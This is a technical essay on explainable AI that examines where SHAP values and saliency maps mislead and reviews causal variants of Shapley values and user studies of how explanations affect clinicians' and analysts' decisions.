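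### When SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature first

Huang and Marques-Silva, in *Explainability is Not a Game*, compare SHAP with sufficient sets of features. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature makes it insufficient. They call a feature relevant to the decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

Their example is a model that predicts how many extra-curricular activities a student will take up. It predicts 1 for every honours student. Among other students, it predicts 4 for arts students from non-urban households, 7 for arts students from urban households, and 0 for everyone in humanities or sciences. The case to explain is an honours student in sciences from an urban household. Her honours status alone determines the prediction of 1, so her household and subject are irrelevant.

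To compute SHAP values, they treat all 12 kinds of student as equally common. Revealing that she is an honours student then has these effects:

| Already known | Average before | Average after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 |
| Household | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 |
| Subject | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/6 |
| Household and subject | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes add up to 0, so honours status gets a SHAP value of 0. Her household gets 0.08 and her subject gets −0.5. If the model predicted 2 and 3 activities for the arts students instead of 4 and 7, honours status would get 0.28 and rank first, even though nothing about honours students would have changed.

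Huang and Marques-Silva's *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in yes/no models with arbitrarily many on/off features. According to *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), this still holds if relevance is defined by the smallest sets of features that are enough to determine the output. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) covers models whose output varies continuously. For these models, someone must first decide how large a change counts as a different output, so whether a feature is relevant depends partly on that choice.

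A defender of SHAP can reply that it was not designed to measure relevance in this sense. Learning that a student is in sciences does lower the average number of activities. The two methods also explain different outputs here, since SHAP explains the number of activities, while relevance concerns whether that number is exactly 1. Applied to the yes/no question, SHAP gives honours status 0.5 and the other two features 0.

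Explaining the decision instead of the score doesn't always remove the disagreement. Suppose the compressor's threshold is 0.35 and only the temperature alarm is on. That alarm is enough to trigger a shutdown, so the vibration alarm is irrelevant. But machines with no vibration alarm are shut down less often than the fleet as a whole, 50% instead of 55% if the alarms are independent. The vibration alarm therefore gets a SHAP value of −0.025 for the decision.

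Huang and Marques-Silva point out that earlier work on Shapley explanations had described a value of 0 as meaning no contribution. Their criticism of how researchers have presented SHAP values is therefore fair, and it is a strong reason not to use the values to decide which readings can be ignored. However, among all non-constant yes/no functions of four on/off features, they found no instance of the worst case, in which every relevant feature gets 0 and every irrelevant one gets something else. The most common of the eight problems they defined did appear in more than 99% of these functions.

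### Scores built from sufficient sets

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, blamed the value function for these problems and not Shapley's formula. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, likewise proposed keeping Shapley values and changing the definition of SHAP scores. The value function that Létoffé and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper is

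v(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient set, and 0 otherwise

Shapley's formula then gives the student's honours status 1 and the other features 0. For the compressor, with its threshold of 0.45, the temperature alarm gets 1 and the vibration alarm 0. A feature provably gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores also work when the outputs are categories that can't be averaged.

Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates these scores by sampling; no fast exact method is known yet. On images of handwritten digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average, compared with 281 for SHAP, but it was slower than SHAP on several small tabular datasets.

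The corrected scores do not solve the problem that Fernández-Loría and colleagues raised. For the compressor with both alarms on, each alarm scores 0.5 whether the threshold is 0.35, where either alarm is sufficient, or 0.60, where both are needed. The officer would still need the sets to know what would have cancelled the shutdown.

Scores based on sufficient sets also give no credit to a set that falls just short of being sufficient. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, therefore give partial credit to a set that rules out some of the inputs that would change the decision. In their example with three features, any two are sufficient, so the scores based on sufficient sets give each feature 1/3.

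Three minimal groups of features can change that decision: features 1 and 2 through one changed input, 1 and 3 through four, and 2 and 3 through two. Holding either feature in a group fixed rules out all of that group's changed inputs, so Shapley's formula splits the credit for them equally. Feature 1 gets (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, feature 2 gets 1.5 and feature 3 gets 3, before their formula divides each by the number of groups. Holding feature 3 fixed therefore protects the decision most. These scores are more informative than a three-way tie, but they count every changed input equally, including any that would never occur in practice.

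### Risk scores with a threshold

The quantity the officer should explain depends on how the system turns its predictions into an action. For a risk score with a threshold, it is the margin, or the score minus the threshold. The compressor's margin is 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25. Subtracting a constant changes neither the SHAP values nor the gradient, but the officer can compare them with the margin. Clearing the vibration alarm lowers the score by 0.2, which is less than the margin, and clearing the temperature alarm lowers it by 0.3, which is more. These drops equal the SHAP values only because the reference is a healthy machine and the model is additive.

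When a network chooses between "refer" and "screen again" for a retinal photograph, its margin is the difference between their scores. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises both scores equally. The saliency map for "refer" highlights that pixel, but a map of the margin doesn't, because the pixel doesn't favour either result. The gradient of the final recommendation doesn't help, since it is zero except where the recommendation changes.

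### Optimizers that use predictions

Many systems pass their predictions to an optimizer, a program that looks for the best plan given costs and limits. Suppose a plant has one maintenance crew, and a visit from the crew prevents a failure. Our compressor has a 0.7 risk of a failure that would cost $100,000, so the expected loss is $70,000. A second compressor has only its temperature alarm on, which gives a risk of 0.5, but its failure would cost $120,000, so the expected loss is $60,000. The optimizer therefore assigns the crew to our compressor.

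The explanation should account for the $10,000 by which this plan beats the next best. If both machines were healthy, the difference would be −$4,000. Starting from that reference, SHAP assigns $20,000 to our vibration alarm, $30,000 to our temperature alarm and −$36,000 to the other machine's temperature alarm. This last value is the largest in magnitude, yet an explanation of our compressor's risk would never include that alarm.

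The other machine's vibration alarm gets a SHAP value of 0 because it is off both here and in the reference. If it came on, that machine's expected loss would rise to $84,000 and the crew would go there instead. The plan would also reverse if a failure of our compressor cost $80,000, because its expected loss would then be only $56,000. SHAP can't show this effect of the costs unless the analyst treats them as features.

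Fernández-Loría and colleagues studied a charity's mailing system that multiplied two predictions, the chance that a household would donate and the amount it would give, and chose the top 5% of households. For one chosen household, the lists of the five leading features for each prediction shared only one feature, so neither list explained the choice. The household's average past gift had a negative SHAP value for the predicted amount, but it appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of the decision to send the letter.

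### Models of treatment effect

A patient at high risk may gain much less from a drug than a patient at moderate risk. Some systems therefore estimate a patient's risk with and without a treatment and recommend the treatment when the difference is large enough. The explanation needs to account for that difference. When there are several treatments, it should compare the recommended one with the next best.

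Suppose a second model estimates the compressor's risk after someone cleans its cooler:

risk if left alone = 0.2 + 0.2V + 0.3T

risk after cleaning = 0.2 + 0.2V + 0.1T

The estimated benefit is 0.2T, so it is 0.2 when the temperature alarm is on. With the fleet as the background, the SHAP values for the benefit are 0.1 for the temperature alarm and 0 for the vibration alarm, although vibration ranks first for the risk. Because Shapley values are additive, an analyst can get the same values by subtracting each alarm's SHAP value for the second formula from its value for the first, as long as both use the same background.

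An explanation of risk alone could therefore justify the treatment on the basis of a reading that has no bearing on the treatment's benefit. SHAP values for the benefit avoid that mistake, but they describe the model's estimate and do not show whether cleaning would prevent the failure.

### Learned control policies

A control policy is a rule that chooses an action for each situation, such as how far to open a valve or which way to steer. In reinforcement learning, a program learns its policy by trial and error from rewards. The policy often scores every possible action and chooses the one with the highest score.

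Explaining only the chosen action's score can mislead. Suppose a controller chooses to shut down a compressor, and the next best action is to slow it down. A small rise in temperature adds 3 to both actions' scores, while a small rise in vibration adds 2 to the score for shutting down and 0.5 to the score for slowing down. The gradient of the score for shutting down therefore ranks temperature first. But the gradient of the difference between the two scores is 0 for temperature and 1.5 for vibration, so only the rise in vibration favours shutting down over slowing down.

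Researchers usually want to explain longer stretches of behaviour as well as single decisions, and they often infer a program's strategy from saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers about reinforcement learning. Forty proposed an explanation of what the program had learned, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

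They then tested three claims of this kind on programs trained to play Atari games. They changed the state of the game and redrew the picture from that state, because blurring or erasing pixels can produce pictures that the game would never show. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. The map highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the program had learned to aim at gaps. When they moved the gap sideways or mirrored the whole scene, the highlighting did not consistently follow the gap.

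This is evidence against the program having a general rule of aiming at gaps. But Atrey and colleagues measured the saliency around the gap and not where the program sent the ball, so the program may still have aimed at gaps in some positions.

The second game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character, perhaps because the program used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways, including freezing the score and setting it to random numbers. The program's reward fell by different amounts, often because it died early, while the saliency of the score hardly changed. The map therefore correctly marked the score as important, but it gave little indication of which changes would do the most harm.

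Atrey and colleagues also tested an impression they had from watching Amidar, that enemies became more salient as they came closer to the player. The correlations in recorded play were weak and differed in sign between enemies, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their saliency. They concluded that saliency maps can suggest explanations but can't establish them. The experiments covered only two simple games, but a claim about an industrial controller would need at least as much testing.

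Later work has combined saliency maps with tests of behaviour from the start. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained ten programs with each of four learning algorithms to play Breakout, and added up the saliency that fell on each object. The bricks received about 60% of the saliency for two of the algorithms and about 20% for the other two. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the programs with high brick saliency lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the others played about as well as before. Recolouring the wall and the displayed score had little effect on any of the programs.

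In this case the maps pointed to a real weakness that was not apparent from the game scores. But Beylier and colleagues state that saliency alone can't establish whether a policy uses a feature. Their measure also averages over 50 inputs, so it describes what a program generally depends on, not why it moved left at a particular moment. To explain one action, an engineer can compute the map for the difference between the two leading actions, change the highlighted object in a simulator, and check whether the policy chooses the same action.

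## Whether the explanation supports causal claims about the world

Suppose a worn bearing is making a compressor run hot and vibrate, and the wear will soon make it fail. An operator cools the casing with a fan. The temperature alarm (T) clears and the score falls from 0.7 to 0.4, which is below the 0.45 threshold for recommending a shutdown. The compressor keeps running, but the bearing is still just as worn.

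The counterfactual explanation was correct about the model, since clearing T does cancel the shutdown, but cooling the casing would not prevent the failure. Raskutti and colleagues call a feature causally irrelevant if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged. T fits that definition, even though the model uses it and it is correlated with failures. Marginal SHAP cannot reveal this, because it describes an intervention on the model's inputs, not on the machine.

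### How causes lose credit and other features gain it

The wear is a confounder, a common cause of a reading and the outcome. T is a proxy, a reading that tracks the wear. SHAP credits T because the model has no input for the wear itself.

Proxies are common in clinical data. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* (2026) used SHAP to find what predicts how well patients respond to GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. The paper warns that the leading features may be markers of severe disease or complicated treatment. For example, taking many other medicines might predict a poor response because it is associated with severe disease, and in that case cancelling those prescriptions would not make the GLP-1 drug work better.

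A real cause can also look unimportant when the model has data on one of its effects. Suppose low oil pressure makes a machine overheat, and the heat destroys it. A model given both oil pressure and temperature may use only temperature. Marginal SHAP then assigns oil pressure a value of zero, although restoring the pressure would save the machine. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues point out in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) that marginal values include only a feature's direct effect on the output, so they miss root causes that act through other features.

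Selection can even give a SHAP value the opposite sign from the causal effect. Suppose half the machines in a fleet have worn bearings. Servicing halves a machine's risk of failure, from 0.8 to 0.4 for worn machines and from 0.1 to 0.05 for the others. The crew services 80% of the worn machines and 10% of the others. About 36% of serviced machines then fail, compared with 23% of the rest. If a model's only input is whether a machine has been serviced, servicing gets a SHAP value of about +0.07, as if it caused failures.

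To estimate the benefit of servicing, an analyst would have to compare machines with equal wear. But not everything that predicts servicing distorts the comparison. For example, the crew might follow a rota that has no other connection with failures. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) makes this point about medical treatment: a confounder has to matter for both the treatment and the outcome. Its method uses Shapley values to divide the confounding bias, rather than a prediction, among the features.

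These problems affect any method that explains a prediction. Conversely, an action with a real effect can get little predictive importance (Georgiades and Varnava, *CAS*, 2026).

### A breakfast that seems to protect against diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which a harmless feature appears protective. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test, against the doctor's instructions. The measured glucose is

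G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random variation with a standard deviation of 10. C averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated.

Take three patients who all have a glucose reading of 130. The formula gives the following probabilities of diabetes, and Shapley's formula with the conditional method divides each one's difference from 0.15:

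| Carbohydrate at breakfast | Probability of diabetes | Shapley value of breakfast | Shapley value of glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 60 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 100 | Less than 0.001 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

A large breakfast is enough to explain a glucose reading of 130, but if the patient ate little, diabetes is the likely explanation. Among patients with the same glucose, those who ate less are therefore more likely to have diabetes, even though breakfast size and diabetes are unrelated among patients in general. Statisticians call this collider bias because glucose is a collider, a common effect of two causes.

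The predictions are right, and a doctor who knew what the patient had eaten would reason the same way. But the −0.09 is not evidence that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. Similarly, in a plant that records the air temperature, a good model might lower its score on hot days because the weather partly explains a hot casing, even though hot weather does not help a worn bearing.

### Accurate predictions and wrong what-if answers

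A low error on test data doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, simulated a factory in which batch size affects both the number of workers and energy use, but the number of workers doesn't affect energy use. He trained models on 8,000 batches, tested them on 8,000 more, then asked how much energy the factory would use if every batch had 300 units.

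Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, had an error of about 0.7% on the test batches and 42% on the what-if question, which set the batch size to 300. Its formula contained only productivity and the number of workers, so changing the batch size did not affect its predictions. A boosted-tree model did include batch size, and its error rose from 3.4% to 11.5%. SHAP ranked the number of workers third for that model, with a positive effect on predicted energy use. A manager who took this effect as causal might cut staff to save energy.

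Zapata Gonzalez also trained models that followed the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. These models predicted each quantity only from its direct causes and passed any change along the arrows. Their error on the what-if question was 0.3% for symbolic regression and 0.7% for boosted trees.

The advantage was much smaller on four benchmark datasets. The what-if errors were 104–109% for the causal models and 112–116% for the others, so neither group gave usable answers. The causal models also had the correct graph in every test, which no real factory can count on.

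### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Several methods try to build causal knowledge into the attribution. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function,

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

but reveal the features only in orders that put known causes before their effects. The user has to supply whatever causal order is known, even if it covers only a few features, and the method assumes that this order is right.

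"Asymmetric Shapley values: incorporating causal knowledge into model-agnostic explainability" tests its method on a network that predicts income from census data, placing age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it is associated with later features such as occupation and working hours. This doesn't establish the effect of sex on income, since the method still averages over observed cases.

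Heskes and colleagues change the value function to

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Causal Shapley values evaluate a set of features by the model's average output if someone intervened in the real world to set those features to their observed values and the effects spread to other features. The user supplies a partial causal order. For each group of features with no known order, the user also states whether they are related through a common cause or because they affect one another. The method assumes that this information is correct and that no hidden common cause links one group with another. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, offers both causal and asymmetric Shapley values.

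The choice of causal story can change the explanation a great deal. Suppose one machine in ten has both compressor alarms on, four in ten have only T on, and the rest have neither. For the machine with both alarms on, three stories that fit these data give:

| Why the alarms go together | Causal Shapley values | Asymmetric Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| A worn bearing sets off both | V 0.18, T 0.15 | V 0.245, T 0.085 |
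| Heat causes vibration | V 0.17, T 0.16 | V 0.16, T 0.17 |
| Vibration causes heat | V 0.255, T 0.075 | V 0.33, T 0 |

An engineer has to decide which row is right, because the data cannot determine it. In the first row, the causal values equal the marginal ones, because setting one alarm leaves the other unchanged. The asymmetric values in that row equal the ordinary conditional ones, because there is no causal order to apply. Asymmetric values can also change sharply when the order hardly matters. For example, if a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is on, each input gets a value of ¼. Heskes and colleagues show that declaring one input a cause of the other, with an effect of zero strength, changes the values to 0 and ½.

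Heskes and colleagues' main test of causal Shapley values used bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 °C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and a tree model predicted about 6,100 rentals for the first day and 6,200 for the second. Marginal SHAP gave nearly the same explanation for both days. Causal Shapley values also credited the season, since 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. The researchers find this more natural, but they had no correct answer to compare it with and say that user studies should test it.

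Neither SHAP nor gradient saliency solves the officer's problem with the bearing. Both explain the model's score f(X), so temperature (T) gets an attribution of 0.15 in the first row even though heat plays no part in the failure.

### do-SHAP

Jung and colleagues introduced do-SHAP in 2022. It can explain the outcome itself by replacing the score with Y, such as whether the compressor fails:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

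If wear alone causes failures, both alarms now get an attribution of zero, because setting either one doesn't change the risk. The user must supply a full causal graph and data from the real system, and every combination of values must have some chance of occurring.

The answer must also be identifiable, meaning that the graph and enough data would determine it. Suppose the engineer thinks heat might also damage the compressor, and nobody has measured wear. Hot machines would then fail more often whether heat was harmful or only accompanied wear. No amount of ordinary fleet data can distinguish these possibilities, so do-SHAP cannot produce an answer.

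The original method needed a separate formula, and often separately trained models, for each coalition. In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) instead train one model of the whole causal system and use it to simulate every intervention. They also skip coalitions that must give the same answer as one already computed. For example, if oil pressure affects failure only through temperature, setting the oil pressure makes no difference once the temperature is set. For a system with 100 variables, this cut the time for one explanation from 26 minutes to 21.

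To check accuracy, they simulated 30 datasets of 1,000 cases from a system with known equations. Flexible causal models gave values close to the true ones, whereas a linear model did worse. Marginal SHAP gave too much credit to one variable and too little to two others that acted only through it, as Heskes and colleagues' argument predicts. (It was computing a different quantity, so this was not a mistake in the software.)

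These results used the correct graph, and Parafita and colleagues say the method is sensitive to errors in the graph. They also applied the method to a 2015 health survey to explain who had diabetes, but they based the graph for this survey on common sense and warn that the medical conclusions may not be rigorous. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) makes the exact calculation faster for some graphs but does not show whether a graph is correct.

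### cc-Shapley

On the breakfast example, do-SHAP gives zero to both breakfast and glucose, because neither causes diabetes. That is correct, but unhelpful to a doctor who wants to know which measurement points to the disease. Martin and Haufe therefore observe the feature in question and intervene only on the others. Its importance in the context of S is

E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and cc-Shapley averages this over the contexts with Shapley's usual weights. Setting glucose by force removes its connection with breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast tells nothing about diabetes and gets zero. In the three cases above, glucose keeps its values of 0.44, 0.04 and −0.06.

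The user must supply a causal graph and data, and the method assumes the graph omits no common causes. The values are also no longer complete. For the patient who ate 100 units, they add up to −0.06, while the probability is 0.15 below average.

Martin and Haufe tested the cc-Shapley method on 3,000 random linear systems with eight features, using an algorithm to infer the causal graph from the data. When a second feature was mainly a collider, observing it often changed the first feature's coefficient considerably, but intervening on it did not. On measurements of eight proteins, ordinary Shapley values gave one protein a mixed or negative association with the target, while cc-Shapley values kept the slightly positive association that the protein had on its own. This is the intended result, but the protein data contain no true attributions to check it against.

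One criticism of causal Shapley values is that they give large breakfasts a negative value. That value correctly describes the model, which lowers its output after a large breakfast, and is an error only if someone takes it as a statement about diabetes.

A positive cc-Shapley value is not a reason to change the feature. Glucose receives a positive value because it is a sign of diabetes. The temperature alarm would receive one because it is a sign of a worn bearing, but cooling the machine with a fan would not repair the bearing.

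### The Causal Attribution Score

The Causal Attribution Score (CAS) starts from actions instead of readings. The user declares a set of possible actions, each with a baseline level and a target level. Georgiades and Varnava then define

v_x(S) = E[Y(a(S)) | X = x]

This is the average outcome for cases with characteristics x if someone takes the actions in S and leaves the others at baseline. Suppose the compressor's risk of failure is 0.7 if nobody acts, 0.6 if a mechanic realigns the shaft, 0.3 if the mechanic replaces the bearing, and 0.1 if the mechanic does both. Shapley's formula attributes a change of −0.15 to realigning the shaft and −0.45 to replacing the bearing. CAS converts these into shares of 25% and 75%.

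Estimating the four risks from past records requires strong assumptions. "Replace the bearing" must mean the same thing each time, and work on one machine must not affect another in ways the analysis ignores. Among machines with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of repair must be as good as random. The records must also include every combination of repairs for every kind of machine.

In simulations with three actions and known effects, the average error in the shares was 0.107 for CAS and 0.173 for a method that measures each action's effect alone. CAS picked the most important action 80% of the time, and the other method did so 78% of the time. CAS had no advantage when the actions did not interact.

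Georgiades and Varnava could not use the real datasets to test how well CAS divides credit between actions, because each dataset had only one treatment. Instead, they ran TreeSHAP on the estimated treatment effect to see which characteristics explain why it varies between people. In a Pennsylvania experiment where unemployed people were offered a bonus for finding work, having exactly one dependent ranked 13th for predicting the length of unemployment but 2nd for explaining why the bonus's effect varied.

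That illustrates well how different the two questions are, but the estimated effects were unstable. For one typical person, the effect on the logarithm of unemployment duration was −0.075 in the main run and averaged −0.155 over five reruns, with a standard deviation of 0.12. An exact division of such an estimate is no more reliable than the estimate.

### Whether Shapley values are still needed

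Kumar and colleagues object that fixing the mathematical problems of Shapley explanations adds complexity, such as the need for causal reasoning. The objection is strongest for do-SHAP and CAS. Before they can divide any credit, both methods have to estimate risks such as the risk of failure with and without a new bearing. Anyone who has those estimates can already answer the officer's question.

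A Shapley value can also differ from the effect of the actual repair. Replacing the bearing lowers the risk by 0.4 on its own and by 0.5 after realignment, but its Shapley value is −0.45, the average of the two effects. Georgiades and Varnava themselves advise keeping the signed effects when choosing an action, since a share of 75% doesn't show whether the action helps or harms.

Frye and colleagues argue that full causal knowledge is rare and that partial knowledge is still worth using. Asymmetric Shapley values, for example, can use a single known cause. That works for explaining a score, but knowing that age comes before occupation is not enough to estimate the effect of changing someone's occupation.

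The case for Shapley values is stronger when a failure has several causes. An incident report may have to divide responsibility between a worn bearing, a misaligned shaft and a missed inspection. Estimating a single effect doesn't do this, but Shapley's formula offers one consistent way to do it. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) assigns credit to the arrows of a causal graph instead of the features, so a reader can follow a fault from its origin through its later effects. For a maintenance order about one repair, though, a direct estimate of that repair's effect is simpler and more useful.

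The causal graph is the weak point. *Causal SHAP* (2025) learns one from the data for users who have none, but Frye and colleagues note that such algorithms vary widely in performance. Zapata Gonzalez adds that nobody can fully verify a graph in practice. He still recommends drawing one because it makes the assumptions visible, so an engineer can object to a particular arrow.

### Intervening on a pixel or an object

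A causal graph needs variables that mean the same thing in every case. Martin and Haufe point out that images usually don't meet this requirement. The pixel in row 80, column 120 may show a lesion in one patient's retina and healthy tissue in another's, so it makes little sense to ask what that pixel causes. Researchers would first have to extract stable variables, such as the size of a lesion, and doing so is a research field of its own.

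Editing a lesion out of a photograph of a patient's eye tests how the network responds to the image, but it doesn't change the eye. Even treating the real lesion might not stop the disease, because the lesion is one of its effects.

For a car, by contrast, the image comes before the event that matters. Engineers can put a dummy on a test track in dark and then light clothing, keep everything else the same, and measure when the car brakes. Because this test changes a physical object, it supports a claim about what the car does on the road in those conditions. Editing the clothing in recorded images is cheaper and covers more scenes, but it shows only how the network's output changes. It also misses reflections and shadows unless the software redraws them.

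If most training images with a tumour also contain a hospital's mark, a generative model that adds a tumour to an image may add the mark too. An engineer should therefore also compare the edited image with the original and look for changes outside the intended region.

### Evidence for the officer's claims

An experiment is usually the best evidence about an action's effect, because random assignment prevents a machine's condition from influencing whether it is repaired. But an experiment may need more machines than a plant has. A plant would need about 90 machines in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 50% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level.

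When an experiment is impossible, a causal graph combined with data can sometimes replace it. *Decoding the genomic symphony*, a review of machine learning for brain disorders, describes the main steps for medical records: define the effect of interest, assess the assumptions, choose a suitable model and check whether the result survives other reasonable choices. For machines, a physical model can be better. An engineer can calculate how hot a worn bearing should get at the current load, compare that with the measured temperature, and then open the housing to check for wear.

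| Claim | What SHAP or saliency contributes | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging: "The model relies on this sensor" or "on this mark in the image" | Suggests which input or region to test | Model outputs after changing the reading or editing the image; no causal graph of the machine or patient |
| Incident report: "The model recommended shutdown because the temperature alarm was on" | Shows how the alarm contributed to the score, compared with a stated background | The threshold, and the recommendation with the alarm off |
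| Incident report: "The worn bearing caused the failure" | May point to a part worth inspecting | Inspection of the bearing and a physical model of the failure; a causal graph with data if several causes share the blame |
| Maintenance order: "Replacing the bearing will prevent a failure" | Shows which readings raised the score, but not the benefit of the repair | An experiment on similar machines, a tested physical model, or a causal graph with repair records that include wear |
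| Change of treatment: "This drug will help this patient" | Shows which characteristics the model associates with risk or response | A randomised trial in similar patients, or a causal graph with records of treated and untreated patients and the reasons for treatment |

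## What explanations do to the person who decides

A correct SHAP chart may help a safety officer notice that a recommendation to shut down is wrong, or it may only make the recommendation easier to accept. Only experiments with people can show which it does. The most useful ones compare people who see the model's advice alone with people who see the same advice plus an explanation. Many studies instead compare people who get both the advice and an explanation with people who get neither, so they can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

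### Four outcomes that studies often mix

An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and make another worse:

- Accuracy: how often the final decision is right.
- Acceptance of right advice: how often people who were wrong at first switch to a right recommendation.
- Rejection of wrong advice: how often people who were right at first keep their decision when the recommendation is wrong.
- Reported trust: how far people say they trust the model.

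*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured acceptance and rejection separately for 46 physicians. When the advice came with a supporting citation, acceptance of right advice was 77% instead of 34%, but rejection of wrong advice was only 35% instead of 92%. A citation isn't a SHAP chart, and the cited answers may have differed from the others in other ways. But the figures show how a change in accuracy depends on the model. Suppose an officer behaves like these physicians and disagrees with the compressor model in 20 cases out of 100:

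| Officer wrong, model right | Officer right, model wrong | Change in right decisions, low acceptance (34% and 92%) | Change in right decisions, high acceptance (77% and 35%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | +4.7 | +8.3 |
| 10 | 10 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| 5 | 15 | +0.5 | −5.9 |

An officer who accepts more of a model's recommendations makes better decisions when the model is good and worse ones when it is poor. If an explanation makes officers more accepting, an experiment can therefore find that the explanation raises accuracy simply because the model in the experiment was usually right.

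Reported trust is the easiest of the four to measure but the weakest evidence of correct use. Bhusal and colleagues, who trained networks to give steadier saliency maps, showed 65 graduate students with computer vision experience 60 pairs of images and maps each and asked them to rate their trust in the classification from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.02 for maps from ordinary networks, 3.08 for maps from networks trained to withstand harmful changes, and 3.14 for maps from networks that also blurred their internal patterns.

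On the study's two image collections, the networks whose maps the students trusted most were about 80% accurate on normal images and ordinary networks were about 90% accurate, so the most trusted networks made about twice as many mistakes. The students did not have to make a decision or reject wrong advice, so their ratings show which maps they found convincing, but not whether the maps would help them catch an error.

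### Heatmaps from a biased model

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians would catch such errors. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants were shown descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. According to The Hospitalist, 231 of them saw the model's advice alone, and 226 also saw explanations as heatmaps over the chest X-rays.

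Three of the six AI predictions each clinician saw came from deliberately biased models, as Miliard reported in *JAMA research*. One such model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The changes from that figure, in percentage points, come from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* and, for the last cell, from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*:

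| Model | Advice alone | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | About −9 |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased advice. They faithfully showed that the model was responding to bones, but a clinician had to notice this and realise that it was a reason to reject the advice. In the earlier experiment with dog-breed models, people also often failed to reject a defective model when nobody had warned them what to look for.

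The experiment used written cases, so it can't show what happens on a ward, where a doctor can examine the patient again. Accuracy with a biased model also isn't quite the same as rejecting wrong advice, because some patients over 80 do have pneumonia and the model's advice is right for them.

In a study of skin lesions published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care doctors and lay people saw a prediction alone, with a text written by a language model, or with pictures of similar lesions, according to Digital Health Insights. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

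### SHAP charts

For SHAP, the experiment closest to the officer's situation is in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026). It compared eight kinds of Shapley value, including the marginal and conditional methods, with no explanation. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. They always saw the model's score. The explanations added a bar chart of the four largest values and short sentences generated from them, such as "Age value of 70 is high".

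None of the eight explanation methods reliably changed accuracy. The odds of a right decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds without an explanation. For someone who is right 80% of the time without an explanation, this range corresponds to being right about 75% to 83% of the time. Each estimate is uncertain enough that a real change of several percentage points in either direction could have gone unnoticed. But the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times as high with the conditional method and 1.55 times as high with a method based on counterfactual cases.

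The conditional and counterfactual methods produced the largest gains in confidence, but their charts were the least accurate and often put the wrong feature first. To save time, the software estimated SHAP values with a trained network, and the researchers checked these estimates against a long KernelSHAP run. The estimates matched that run on the leading feature only 63% of the time for the conditional method and 53% for the counterfactual one, compared with 80% to 90% for the other six methods.

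Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call this a severe risk of automation bias, the habit of following a machine too readily. That goes a little beyond their results, which don't separate accepting right advice from accepting wrong advice. Still, model error had by far the strongest association with wrong decisions in their analysis, and adding a chart did not reliably improve accuracy.

In the same study, technical scores didn't predict what people found useful. The method with the best insertion score (the removal test that restores the top-ranked features first) also had the most concentrated values, and participants rated it confusing. An engineer still needs removal tests to check faithfulness, but can't use them to predict how an operator will react.

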